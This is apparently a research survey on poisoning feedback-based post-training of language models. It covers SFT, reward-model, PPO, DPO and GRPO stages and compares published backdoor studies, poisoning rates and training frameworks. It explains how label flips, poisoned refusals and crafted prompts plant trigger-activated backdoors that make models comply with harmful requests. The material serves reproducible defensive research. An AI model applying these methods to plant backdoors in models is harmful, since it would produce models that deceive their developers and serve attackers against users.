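# Shared training pipelines and public poisoned checkpoints for research on feedback poisoning

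## How feedback training works and where it can be poisoned

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers then turn it into an assistant during post-training, much of which uses feedback. People or other models compare or score the model's answers, and further training makes the favoured kinds of answer more likely. In feedback poisoning, an attacker alters some of the preference pairs, rewards or prompts so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants.

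The attacker usually wants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, a phrase or some other feature. The hidden behaviour is called the payload, and it can range from naming a brand or switching language to complying with harmful requests. Researchers measure a backdoor's strength by its attack success rate, the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the model shows the payload. They also test the model without the trigger, because a backdoor is easy to notice if the payload also appears in ordinary use.

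The basic unit of feedback is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled as better. Suppose a prompt asks how to get into a neighbour's locked shed. One answer is a refusal that suggests asking the neighbour, and the other begins explaining how to get past the lock. An honest annotator instructed to favour harmless answers labels the refusal as better. In the formulas below, $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ is the answer labelled as better and $y^-$ is the other answer. In the public Anthropic dataset that most of these studies use, the same annotator wrote each prompt and ranked its two answers, so a dishonest annotator controls both the wording of the prompt and which answer is labelled as better.

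### From example answers to a reward model

The classic sequence comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers by minimising $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The shed pair can already enter at this stage. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) fine-tuned their models on each prompt with its preferred answer and left out the rejected answer.

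An attacker at this stage chooses the exact words that the model imitates. The attacker usually adds the trigger to a harmful prompt and replaces the refusal with a compliant answer. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor this way in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They found that it was highly effective immediately after SFT, but that clean feedback training afterwards reduced its success rate to nearly zero.

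Next comes the reward model, a model that gives an answer a numerical score. Developers typically take the SFT model and add a final layer that outputs one number. They then train it on preference pairs with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\right]$$

$r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\phi$ is the reward model's adjustable parameters. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability, following the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer depends only on that gap. If the refusal in the shed pair scores 2 points above the other answer, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points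 below, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the labelled order.

Flipping the label swaps $y^+$ and $y^-$, so the same training step pushes the scores the wrong way. If an attacker flips only pairs whose prompts contain the trigger, the reward model learns to score refusals higher in general but compliance higher when the trigger is present. Rando and Tramèr found that reward models poisoned this way ranked about three quarters of ordinary test pairs correctly, as clean models did, but fewer than half of triggered pairs.

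### Why the final model is harder to reach

Classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then optimises the language model against the reward model, usually with an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The objective is:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

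The language model $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is its distribution over possible answers to $x$. In this stage $\mathcal{D}$ supplies only prompts. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting point, normally the SFT model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over answers sampled from $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as $\pi_\theta$ gives more probability to answers that are unlikely under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$; $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Without it, training could push the language model towards strange answers that score well only because the reward model was never trained on anything like them.

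This stage uses only the prompt from the shed pair, not the label or the two written answers. The language model writes new answers to the prompt, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the high-scoring ones more likely in small, limited steps. An annotator who flips labels affects the reward model directly but the final model only indirectly, because the annotator can neither choose the new answers nor label them.

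For the poisoning to affect the final model, triggered prompts have to appear again in the PPO stage. Rando and Tramèr assume they do, because the developers of the original dataset reused their prompts. The language model also has to write a harmful answer to such a prompt at least occasionally, since PPO can reinforce only what the model samples, and the extra reward has to outweigh the KL penalty. In their experiments, poisoning the final model took roughly ten times the poisoning rate that was enough to mislead the reward model.

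Sanderson and colleagues add evidence on the sampling problem. In their PPO runs, poisoning only the SFT data or only the reward-model data left almost no backdoor in the final model. Poisoning both worked in the larger models but failed in the smallest, which has 1.7 billion parameters. A plausible explanation is that the poisoned SFT data supplies the harmful answers and the poisoned reward model then reinforces them. Poisoning both may not always be necessary, since Rando and Tramèr, working with other models and settings, report that their attack succeeds even when the SFT data is clean.

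### DPO: the same pair without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective above. For any reward $r$, the model that maximises it is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, but the two answers in a pair share a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

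$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The symbols mean the same as before, but an answer's score now depends on how much more likely the answer is under the trained model than under the reference model. The language model trains directly on the shed pair and its label, so flipping the label reverses the direction in which the pair pushes the model.

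*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves this for log-linear policies, simple models in which differences between log-probabilities are linear in the parameters. Flipping one label shifts the gradient, the direction of the next training step, by a fixed vector, whatever the current parameters are. The same holds for a linear reward model, but for more complex models the shift generally varies during training. Sanderson and colleagues saw the contrast in practice. In their experiments, flipped labels alone could plant a complete backdoor through DPO but had almost no effect through PPO.

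Even direct influence gives an attacker only partial control. In an experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a tenth of the DPO pairs favoured answers that expressed a negative stance towards AI. After training, the models gave the attacker's answer the higher probability on nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but that preference carried over only partly to what they wrote on new prompts. A model can rank one answer above another and still rarely write it, because both answers may remain improbable.

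### Rewards from automatic checks

Many recent pipelines add a stage in which a program checks the model's answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented post-training recipe, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for this. RLVR keeps the PPO objective and its KL penalty but replaces the reward model's score with a function $v(x,y)$, which equals a constant (10 in that work) if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. *Tulu 3* used about 30,000 prompts for this stage, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can test. The open models in *Olmo 3* (2025) go through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, so preference pairs and automatic checks shape the same model.

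A common algorithm for this stage is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO needs a value model, a second large network that estimates how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. For each prompt the language model writes a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each answer's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

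Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct and receive a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0, the correct ones get an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6.

Sanderson and colleagues leave GRPO out of their experiments because they regard it as "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction". A rule scores the answers, so there are no outside preference labels for an attacker to flip. Two months earlier, in *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) had planted a backdoor in models trained with GRPO without changing the verifier (the program that checks answers) or using any preference labels.

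The attack poisoned only the prompts. Each poisoned prompt combined an ordinary checkable problem with a harmful request, and its instructions steered the model so that a refusal ended the answer before the solution. The verifier checked only the solution, so answers that complied and then solved the problem received the reward, while refusals received none. GRPO's comparison within each group amplified the difference. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, the attack success rate was 67.1%, compared with 15.6% for the same model after clean training. Accuracy at mathematics and safety on untriggered prompts hardly changed. The attack used 200 poisoned prompts, and that number worked about equally well in larger and smaller training sets.

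The trigger in this attack is a long block of instructions, and it works to some extent as a jailbreak (a prompt that talks a model out of its safety training) even on an unpoisoned model. On one set of harmful requests, it raised the unpoisoned model's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 18%. With the trigger, the poisoned model's rate reached 59%, so the poisoned training accounts for most of the effect, though not all. Guo and colleagues concede that a trigger this long is easier to detect than a short one.

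Both papers can be right because they concern different inputs. Rule-based rewards remove the preference labels, but every reinforcement-learning method still needs prompts that someone has to supply. Sanderson and colleagues also assume that one trusted operator runs the training. They acknowledge *Hail to the Thief* (2025) as an exception, because it considers GRPO training in which untrusted machines generate some of the answers and can poison the training through them.

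However, their description of GRPO as an algorithm without a learned reward model is too broad. GRPO dropped the value model, but in *DeepSeekMath* a trained reward model still scored the answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), rules scored mathematics, code and logic, while a reward model trained on 66,000 preference pairs scored helpfulness on general requests. Flipped labels among those pairs could affect the language model through GRPO, just as they could through PPO. The exposure would be short, because the developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, after finding that longer use could lead the language model to exploit flaws in the reward model. *Ministral 3* (2026) adds another source of reward, a language model that judges each answer against a written checklist. An attacker there would try to influence the checklist or the judge.

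PPO does not always use preference-based rewards, as *Tulu 3* shows. Some preference data still influenced that training, because the developers initialized PPO's value model from a reward model trained on preference pairs. A reader also can't tell from an algorithm's name whether training includes a KL penalty. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3 uses a variant of GRPO without one. Anyone assessing the risk of poisoning has to trace where the prompts came from and what produced the scores, including the data used to train any model that did the scoring.

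### Sharing data, pipelines and checkpoints

A group that studies feedback poisoning can share its poisoned data, the pipeline that trains on it, or the resulting checkpoint (the model's weights saved at some point in training). Each lets other researchers check something different.

Another group can use the data to count the altered pairs, confirm the poisoning rate and test filters that flag suspicious pairs before training, but it has to train its own model to confirm the attack success rate. If its result differs, it will not know whether the attack is fragile or its training settings were different.

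A reference pipeline is a fixed, public combination of base model, data, training code, settings and measurements that different studies can run unchanged. Other researchers can use it to check whether a result repeats, then change one element at a time, such as using DPO in place of PPO. They still have to pay for the computing, and they may not end up with the same model. Rando and Tramèr describe RLHF as brittle and say it easily degenerates into useless text. Tulu 3's final models came from partway through the training runs, so a complete pipeline also has to specify when to stop training.

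A checkpoint lets another group measure the attack success rate on the original model and compare defences on identical weights without any training. It cannot be used to test a data filter, and it reveals little about how the backdoor got there. Checkpoints from earlier stages provide some of that information. With the poisoned reward model, for example, researchers can tell whether an attack failed during reward modelling or during PPO. Rando and Tramèr released their code, their poisoned reward models and the language models they trained against those reward models. Sanderson and colleagues released their code but not their poisoned models, so outsiders can repeat the training but cannot test a defence on the models behind the published numbers.

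## Why published poisoning results cannot be compared directly

Two groups that studied poisoned PPO training disagree about whether flipping preference labels is enough to plant a backdoor. Rando and Tramèr reported in 2023 that it is enough once the attacker controls about 5% of the preference pairs. Sanderson and colleagues reported in June 2026 that flipping 5% of the pairs had almost no effect unless the attacker had also poisoned the SFT data. Both groups used the same public preference data, but almost everything else in their pipelines differed, and neither published the run that would explain the disagreement.

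### Two experiments on the same pairs

Rando and Tramèr started from LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and the harmlessness part of the Anthropic dataset, in which annotators picked the less harmful of two answers. To imitate a dishonest annotator, they took a random 0.5% to 10% of the pairs, added a trigger to the end of each prompt and swapped the two labels.

The unpoisoned 7B reward model ranked 73% of triggered test pairs correctly. Even the lowest poisoning rate, 0.5% of training pairs, cut that to 42.5%. At 5% the figure was 28.2%, and at 10% it was only one point lower. The 13B reward model's accuracy fell similarly, from 76.3% to 45.1% and then 28.7%.

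Planting a backdoor in the language model required more poisoned data. After PPO, Rando and Tramèr had each model answer 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a judge reward model. A general backdoor appeared at a 5% poisoning rate in both model sizes and grew stronger at 10%. The threshold depended on other settings. With two passes over the PPO data instead of one, 3% was enough to produce a weaker backdoor. A 3% rate was also enough when all the poisoned prompts concerned a single harmful topic, although the backdoor then worked poorly on other topics.

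Sanderson and colleagues worked with Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models (1.7B, 4B and 8B). Their SFT data contained 20,000 general instructions and 4,500 harmful requests with refusals, and they poisoned some of the refusals. They then flipped some of the Anthropic harmlessness pairs, much as Rando and Tramèr had, and trained on the pairs using either DPO or a reward model and PPO.

Very little SFT poison was enough to make the PPO attack work in the larger models. In Llama 3 8B, with 5% of the pairs flipped, altering about 23 refusals (0.5% of them) clearly separated the scores of triggered and ordinary answers. The attack failed on the smallest model even when the group combined SFT poison with flipping 10% of the pairs.

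The strongest evidence that poisoning the reward model alone fails comes from Llama 3 8B, where the scores separated only when the attack reached both stages. A matching grid of success rates is labeled as the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Sanderson and colleagues describe the combined attack as largely successful there. The label is probably a mistake, because they also find that this Qwen model resists the combined attack.

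### What could explain the disagreement

The SFT data is the most obvious possible explanation for the difference. Rando and Tramèr also put their altered pairs into SFT, "out of simplicity". They state in a footnote that the attack works without this, but give no scores. Their counts of altered pairs (212 at 0.5% and 4,253 at 10%) imply that the harmlessness set has about 42,500 training pairs, so their 5% runs included roughly 2,125 poisoned SFT examples. That many might have affected the LLaMA-2 results if 23 could change the outcome for Llama 3 8B.

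The two sets of poisoned examples differ in content, which probably explains their different results after SFT. Rando and Tramèr also trained 7B models with SFT alone, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, and found no backdoor that carried over to new prompts. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 2% of their refusals (90 examples) and got a success rate above 90% straight after SFT. The 2026 attack pairs the trigger with a fully compliant answer, surrounded by thousands of refusals to similar requests. Flipping a pair in the Anthropic data only promotes the answer that an annotator liked less, which may be harmless. In one flipped pair that Sanderson and colleagues print, the prompt asks for help with violence and both answers are evasive.

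Refusal training is another possible explanation, because PPO can reinforce only what the model samples, and a model that has just learned from 4,500 refusals will seldom write a harmful answer. The LLaMA-2 models were instead trained on answers that annotators preferred to a worse alternative, which teaches refusal much less strongly. Clean PPO made these models substantially more harmless, so after SFT alone they probably still complied with harmful requests often enough for a poisoned reward model to reward compliance, though Rando and Tramèr did not report how often.

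The pipelines differ in other ways that could matter:

| | Rando and Tramèr | Sanderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B | Llama 3 8B; Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B |
| SFT data | Preferred answers from the Anthropic pairs | General instructions and refusals |
| PPO training | Public Safe-RLHF code | LoRA adapters |
| KL coefficient | Tuned during the experiments | 0.3 |
| Trigger | One word, out of place in the prompt | An ordinary English phrase |
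| Test prompts | From the Anthropic dataset | From the source of the SFT refusals |
| Main measure | Scores from a judge reward model | Share of compliant answers, plus scores |

Sanderson and colleagues used different training settings for DPO and PPO, so their comparison of the two methods also reflects those settings. They trained all the model's weights in SFT and DPO. For PPO they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, and they raised the learning rate to compensate. They also used a KL coefficient of 0.3 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO. If the rewards are on a similar scale, the stronger penalty keeps the PPO-trained model closer to its starting point.

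The choice of test prompts may have favoured the SFT attack. Sanderson and colleagues took their test requests from the same collection as the poisoned refusals, while the flipped pairs came from the Anthropic data, so a backdoor planted through the pairs had to carry over to a different kind of request. This can't be the whole explanation, because pairs from the same source, flipped the same way, worked very well through DPO.

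The most informative single run would be Rando and Tramèr's pipeline at 5% poisoning, with clean SFT data and published scores. If the backdoor disappeared, the two studies would largely agree, and the 5% threshold would apply to an attack on two stages of training. If it survived, something else would explain the disagreement, and the next run should be Sanderson and colleagues' pipeline without the 4,500 refusals, poisoning only the preference pairs. Both runs should be repeated at 10%. Sanderson and colleagues report that poisoning the reward model alone fails at 5%, the same rate at which Rando and Tramèr first saw a general backdoor, so a small shift in the threshold could explain the whole disagreement. Counting how often each SFT model complies with triggered requests before PPO begins would take even less compute and would test the sampling explanation directly.

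### Earlier attacks and the sampling explanation

Two older studies are consistent with the idea that PPO and similar methods amplify what a model already does. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model write longer answers, which would cost users more where providers charge by length. They gave LLaMA-7B clean SFT on general instructions, flipped 5% of the labels in a separate safety dataset, and then trained a reward model and ran PPO. To choose which labels to flip, they looked for pairs where the rejected answer was longer and a clean reward model scored both answers similarly for safety, then took the pairs with the largest gap in length.

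The resulting model wrote a longer answer than the clean model on 73.1% of test prompts. When the same number of labels were flipped at random among pairs whose rejected answer was longer, the figure was 57.1%. In a backdoor version, the model wrote longer answers to 70.2% of questions that opened with one common word, compared with 54.4% of other prompts. So poisoned labels affected a PPO-trained model without help from SFT. Length is an easy target, though, because every model already writes answers of varying length, so PPO has long ones to reinforce from the first step.

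*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks meant to make a model mention a chosen company or group favourably or unfavourably. The attacks had no trigger, so they were feedback poisoning without a backdoor. The paper used Best-of-N training instead of PPO. The language model, an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, wrote 32 answers to each prompt and was then trained on the one the reward model scored highest. An attack counted as successful if the share of target answers rose and reached at least 10%, and 18 of 24 attacks met this standard after three rounds.

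Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned both the SFT data and the reward-model data. Every attack succeeded when the SFT model already produced the target in more than 5.3% of its samples. They infer that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably succeed only with targets that a clean model mentions often enough, but they did not run that attack. They approximated the opposite case by having a clean reward model choose among the poisoned language model's answers, and it picked few target answers until those made up a majority. This supports the sampling explanation, but getting FLAN-T5 to name a soft drink is very different from getting a refusal-trained model to comply with harmful requests.

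### Is DPO easier to poison than PPO?

Sanderson and colleagues found a large gap between DPO and PPO. In their smallest model, flipping 2% of the preference pairs gave a 100% attack success rate with DPO, while flipping 5% gave a rate near zero with PPO. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found almost no gap between the two methods.

Dutta and colleagues studied triggers that vary in wording. The attacker adds angry sentences to violent requests, and the backdoor is meant to respond to new angry sentences too. As a baseline, Dutta and colleagues also used the fixed trigger from Rando and Tramèr. With that trigger and a 1% poisoning rate, the attack on Gemma 2B succeeded on 67.5% of prompts after DPO and 62.5% after PPO. At a 10% rate, it succeeded more often after PPO (70.1%) than after DPO (68.0%). The angry triggers worked somewhat better through DPO at both rates. Dutta and colleagues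 conclude that DPO is more vulnerable, in line with an earlier comparison by Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025), but the differences are only a few percentage points.

A success rate above 60% after PPO with 1% poisoning is also hard to reconcile with Rando and Tramèr's threshold of 5%, especially since Dutta and colleagues say they followed the same training pipeline. The study's design could explain the difference. Its overview of the attack shows the poisoned data entering SFT as well as DPO, and if the PPO runs began from similar SFT models, the gap between DPO and PPO should shrink. Dutta and colleagues also altered only violent requests and tested on violent requests, and Rando and Tramèr had already found that a narrower attack needs less poison.

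The measures differ too. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label each answer as harmful or not. Their PPO-trained models also gave harmful answers to 22% to 25% of normal inputs, and the tables comparing attacks include no unpoisoned model. Some of the 62% may therefore reflect weak safety training rather than the trigger. The size of the gap will remain unknown until someone runs both algorithms from the same clean SFT model, with the same pairs and comparable penalties.

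### What a poisoning rate counts

Sanderson and colleagues argue that an attacker does better by splitting a fixed budget between SFT and DPO than by using it all on DPO. They calculate the budget by adding the two poisoning rates, but these are shares of different datasets. The SFT rate is a share of the 4,500 refusals, so one per cent is 45 examples. The DPO rate is a share of the preference pairs, and one per cent of the roughly 42,500 pairs in the full harmlessness set is about 425.

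Converting their results for the smallest Qwen model into counts, on the assumption that they used the full set of pairs, gives this:

| SFT rate | DPO rate | Sum of rates | Poisoned SFT examples | Flipped pairs | Total altered | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 23 | 425 | 448 | 100% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0 | 638 | 638 | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 90 | 213 | 303 | 60.8% |

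The first two rows have the same nominal budget, but the split attack alters about 30% fewer examples, so the benefit of splitting is larger than the rates suggest. The third row is the smallest attack of the three, although Sanderson and colleagues present it as a larger total budget that achieves less. It is therefore not evidence that putting more poison into SFT is inefficient. A fair test would hold the total at 448 and change only the split, for example to 90 SFT examples and 358 pairs.

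Even the number of poisoned examples is an imperfect measure of how difficult an attack is. An attacker has to write a harmful answer to poison an SFT example, but only has to add a trigger and swap the label to poison a preference pair. The attacker may also have access to only one of the two datasets.

The same problem makes rates from different studies misleading. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) poisoned 3% of the full Anthropic dataset, which has 160,800 training pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. That is about 4,800 altered pairs, more than Rando and Tramèr altered at 10%. Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 pairs to a set of 349,000 and called it 1%. In the same attack, the 2,000 target answers among those pairs made up 5.1% of the SFT data, about five times the stated rate, because that stage used only one answer per prompt.

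Even if studies used the same count and denominator for poisoned pairs, they could still differ in how they chose which pairs to poison. Wang and colleagues found that careful selection made a large difference, but Rando and Tramèr found that picking the most harmful conversations worked about as well as picking at random.

Training settings change the strength of each flip as well. For the simple log-linear models in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, an attacker who wants DPO to end at exactly chosen parameters must flip at least

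$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert_2}{2\beta}$$

labels, where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean loss at those parameters. Each flip shifts the gradient by an amount proportional to $\beta$, so with a smaller $\beta$ the attacker may need more flips to cancel a given $g^\dagger$. The bound does not carry over directly to large language models, but it shows why a rate needs its $\beta$ beside it. Sanderson and colleagues state theirs. Fu and colleagues list the learning rate, batch size and adapter settings in their table of training settings but leave out $\beta$, although their code is public.

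### One recipe, very different results

*PoisonBench* comes closest to a controlled comparison. Fu and colleagues trained 22 base models with LoRA adapters, first with SFT on clean data and then with one pass of DPO on poisoned pairs. In their main attack, they added a trigger to the prompt and had GPT-4o-mini lightly rewrite the preferred answer to mention a chosen brand or political term. Attack success is the share of triggered answers that mention the term, minus the share for a model trained on clean data.

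With the recipe and the 3% poisoning rate fixed, the attack's average success over four terms ranged from 0.7 points in Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 in Qwen1.5-14B. The choice of term mattered as much as the choice of model. In Llama-2-7B, success was 4 points for Tesla, 72 for immigration, 95 for Starbucks and 96 for Trump. Studies that tested only Tesla or only Starbucks would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about this model's resistance to the attack.

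Rando and Tramèr found no difference in robustness between LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, but in the brand and politics attack the same two models averaged 67 and 12 points. Robustness to one payload is also a poor predictor of robustness to another. Fu and colleagues ran a second attack that flipped labels in another dataset, UltraFeedback, to make triggered answers less helpful, honest, truthful or obedient to instructions, and measured the drop in a reward model's score. The two LLaMA-2 models lost similar amounts, 20 and 24 points, while Yi-1.5-9B, which was nearly immune to the first attack, lost 27.

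Changing the trigger could affect results just as much. For Llama 3 8B and the Tesla payload, results ranged from 5 to 97 points across eight triggers. Triggers that made no sense in context tended to work best, and the benchmark's default, a natural question, scored only 6. The low scores in the main ranking may partly reflect that default. Trigger choice may also help explain the PPO disagreement, since Rando and Tramèr used an out-of-place word and Sanderson and colleagues used a natural phrase. Rando and Tramèr found that the choice hardly affected their reward models, but Fu and colleagues' results come from DPO-trained language models, where the effect may differ.

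By comparison, the choice among DPO-like algorithms made a modest difference. Fu and colleagues tried five of them on Llama-2-7B with a label-flipping attack, and average success ranged from 23 to 30 points. They did not test PPO.

No general formula converts a result at a 1% poisoning rate into a result at 3%. Fu and colleagues fitted the relation $\log f = ar + b$, where $f$ is how often the model mentions the target and $r$ is the poisoning rate, but the slope $a$ varies by model. When the target is Tesla, going from 1% to 3% multiplies the frequency by about 6.5 in Phi-2 and by about 18 in Llama 3 8B. The fits are also rough, and one predicts a frequency above 100% at a rate of 3%.

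Results are also hard to compare when researchers poison models or measure the effects at different training stages. Fu and colleagues found that moving the same kind of poison from DPO to SFT raised average success in Phi-2 from 4 to 86 points. They do not say whether clean preference training followed the poisoned SFT. The answer could reverse the conclusion, because Sanderson and colleagues found that clean DPO and clean PPO suppressed almost all of an SFT backdoor.

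### Learning a preference and acting on it

The preference experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026) shows how much a poisoning result depends on what the study measures. Wu and colleagues started with Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both already trained with SFT on the Anthropic data, and ran one pass of DPO with LoRA, poisoning 10% of the pairs. The trigger was any prompt about AI, and the payload was an unrequested negative opinion about AI. The rejected answer in each poisoned pair gave similar information without the opinion.

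After DPO, the share of poisoned pairs on which Pythia gave the attacker's answer the higher probability rose from 6.5% to 98.7%. For Qwen, it rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. When the models wrote their own answers to new prompts about AI, the share expressing the negative opinion rose from 1% to 30% for Pythia and from 1% to 7% for Qwen.

Each figure comes from a single run, so the gap between the two models could partly be chance. The gap between preference and behaviour is too wide to attribute to chance, although preference was measured on training pairs and behaviour on new prompts. That gap also contrasts with the near-complete success that Sanderson and colleagues achieved with DPO at far lower poisoning rates, using a fixed phrase as the trigger and compliance as the payload. Comparisons also depend on how success is defined, since the 10% threshold in *Best-of-Venom* would count Pythia's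 final share as a success and Qwen's as a failure, even though Qwen had learned the poisoned preference slightly more completely.

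## A common training recipe and its compute budget

A few extra runs could settle the disagreement about poisoned PPO training, but only if one group made them all with the same code and settings. A reference pipeline lets any group do this. It has to fix every choice that could change the attack success rate, except the one under study. Naming the algorithm specifies few of these choices. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) cites earlier work in which code-level choices explained much of the reported gap between PPO and an older algorithm, TRPO. It also cites a guide that lists 37 implementation details for PPO alone.

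### The open frameworks

Researchers usually start from an open framework, a library that combines text generation, scoring and training, instead of writing all this code themselves. Their choice of framework determines many details before they change any settings.

Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models, maintains the training library TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning). TRL's documentation lists stable trainers for SFT, DPO, reward models and GRPO, but marks the PPO trainer as experimental and warns that anything in the experimental part "may change or be removed in any release without notice". A study that poisons DPO can therefore use stable code, while one that follows the classic route through a reward model to PPO has to depend on an experimental trainer.

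The documented test of that PPO code is also narrow. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* describes training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise forum posts. An automated judge preferred the PPO-trained model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the SFT model's. This is good evidence that the code optimises a reward, but it doesn't show how the code behaves on refusals in a model eight times larger.

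Two other frameworks, verl (maintained by ByteDance) and OpenRLHF (not backed by a company), are designed for larger reinforcement-learning runs. Both offer PPO and GRPO and can pass text generation to a separate engine such as vLLM, because generating the answers takes much of the time. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes OpenRLHF as a practical choice for researchers who want to try methods without building the infrastructure.

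The two projects change at very different speeds. Pan searched the code of seven frameworks for training methods published since 2025 and found 30 in verl, 24 in TRL and 9 in OpenRLHF. As of mid-October 2026, OpenRLHF's main code had not changed since 17 September. A slow pace suits a reference pipeline, but a project that is no longer updated will eventually fail to run on new hardware.

The Allen Institute for AI develops open-instruct, the code behind Tulu 3 and OLMo 3. Its main attraction is the accompanying recipe, since the OLMo 3 developers published data and settings for all three stages (SFT, then DPO, then RLVR). Researchers could add poisoned pairs to the DPO stage and leave the rest unchanged. They would need to add code to test the classic attack, because the last stage has no reward model trained on preference pairs.

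Rando and Tramèr built their experiments on Safe-RLHF, which a group at Peking University released in 2023. Running the original Safe-RLHF code on the poisoned pairs would not repeat their study, so the modified code that Rando and Tramèr published is the better starting point. They added examples of garbled text to the reward model's training data as rejected answers, and they tuned the KL coefficient and the length of training. These steps fixed some, but not all, of the problems with useless or badly formatted answers. Their PPO loss also includes an extra term that trains the model on ordinary text to preserve its general abilities.

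### One algorithm, several implementations

The same algorithm can produce different models in different frameworks. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) identifies three GRPO defaults that differ between TRL, verl and OpenRLHF without any warning to the user. These defaults determine whether groups whose answers all earned the same reward are discarded, whether every token or every answer counts equally in the loss, and whether the limit on raising an answer's probability matches the limit on lowering it. TRL alone offers five incompatible variants of GRPO in one settings file, so saying that a model was "trained with GRPO" does not identify the method used.

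Masters and colleagues study the scores of AI agents, not poisoning, but the same defaults could plausibly affect a backdoor. Suppose a model refuses a triggered prompt eight times out of eight. All eight answers earn the same reward, so a framework that discards such groups will replace them with other prompts, and the share of triggered prompts in the batch will no longer match the stated poisoning rate. Counting every token equally also gives longer answers more weight, and compliant answers are usually longer than refusals. Both effects are conjectures that still need to be tested.

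Even the names of settings vary between libraries. Pan gives the example of a higher limit on raising probabilities, which is called "clip_ratio_high" in verl, "epsilon_high" in TRL and "eps_clip_low_high" in OpenRLHF. A reference pipeline should therefore publish the complete settings file with every default written out, not only the values the researchers changed.

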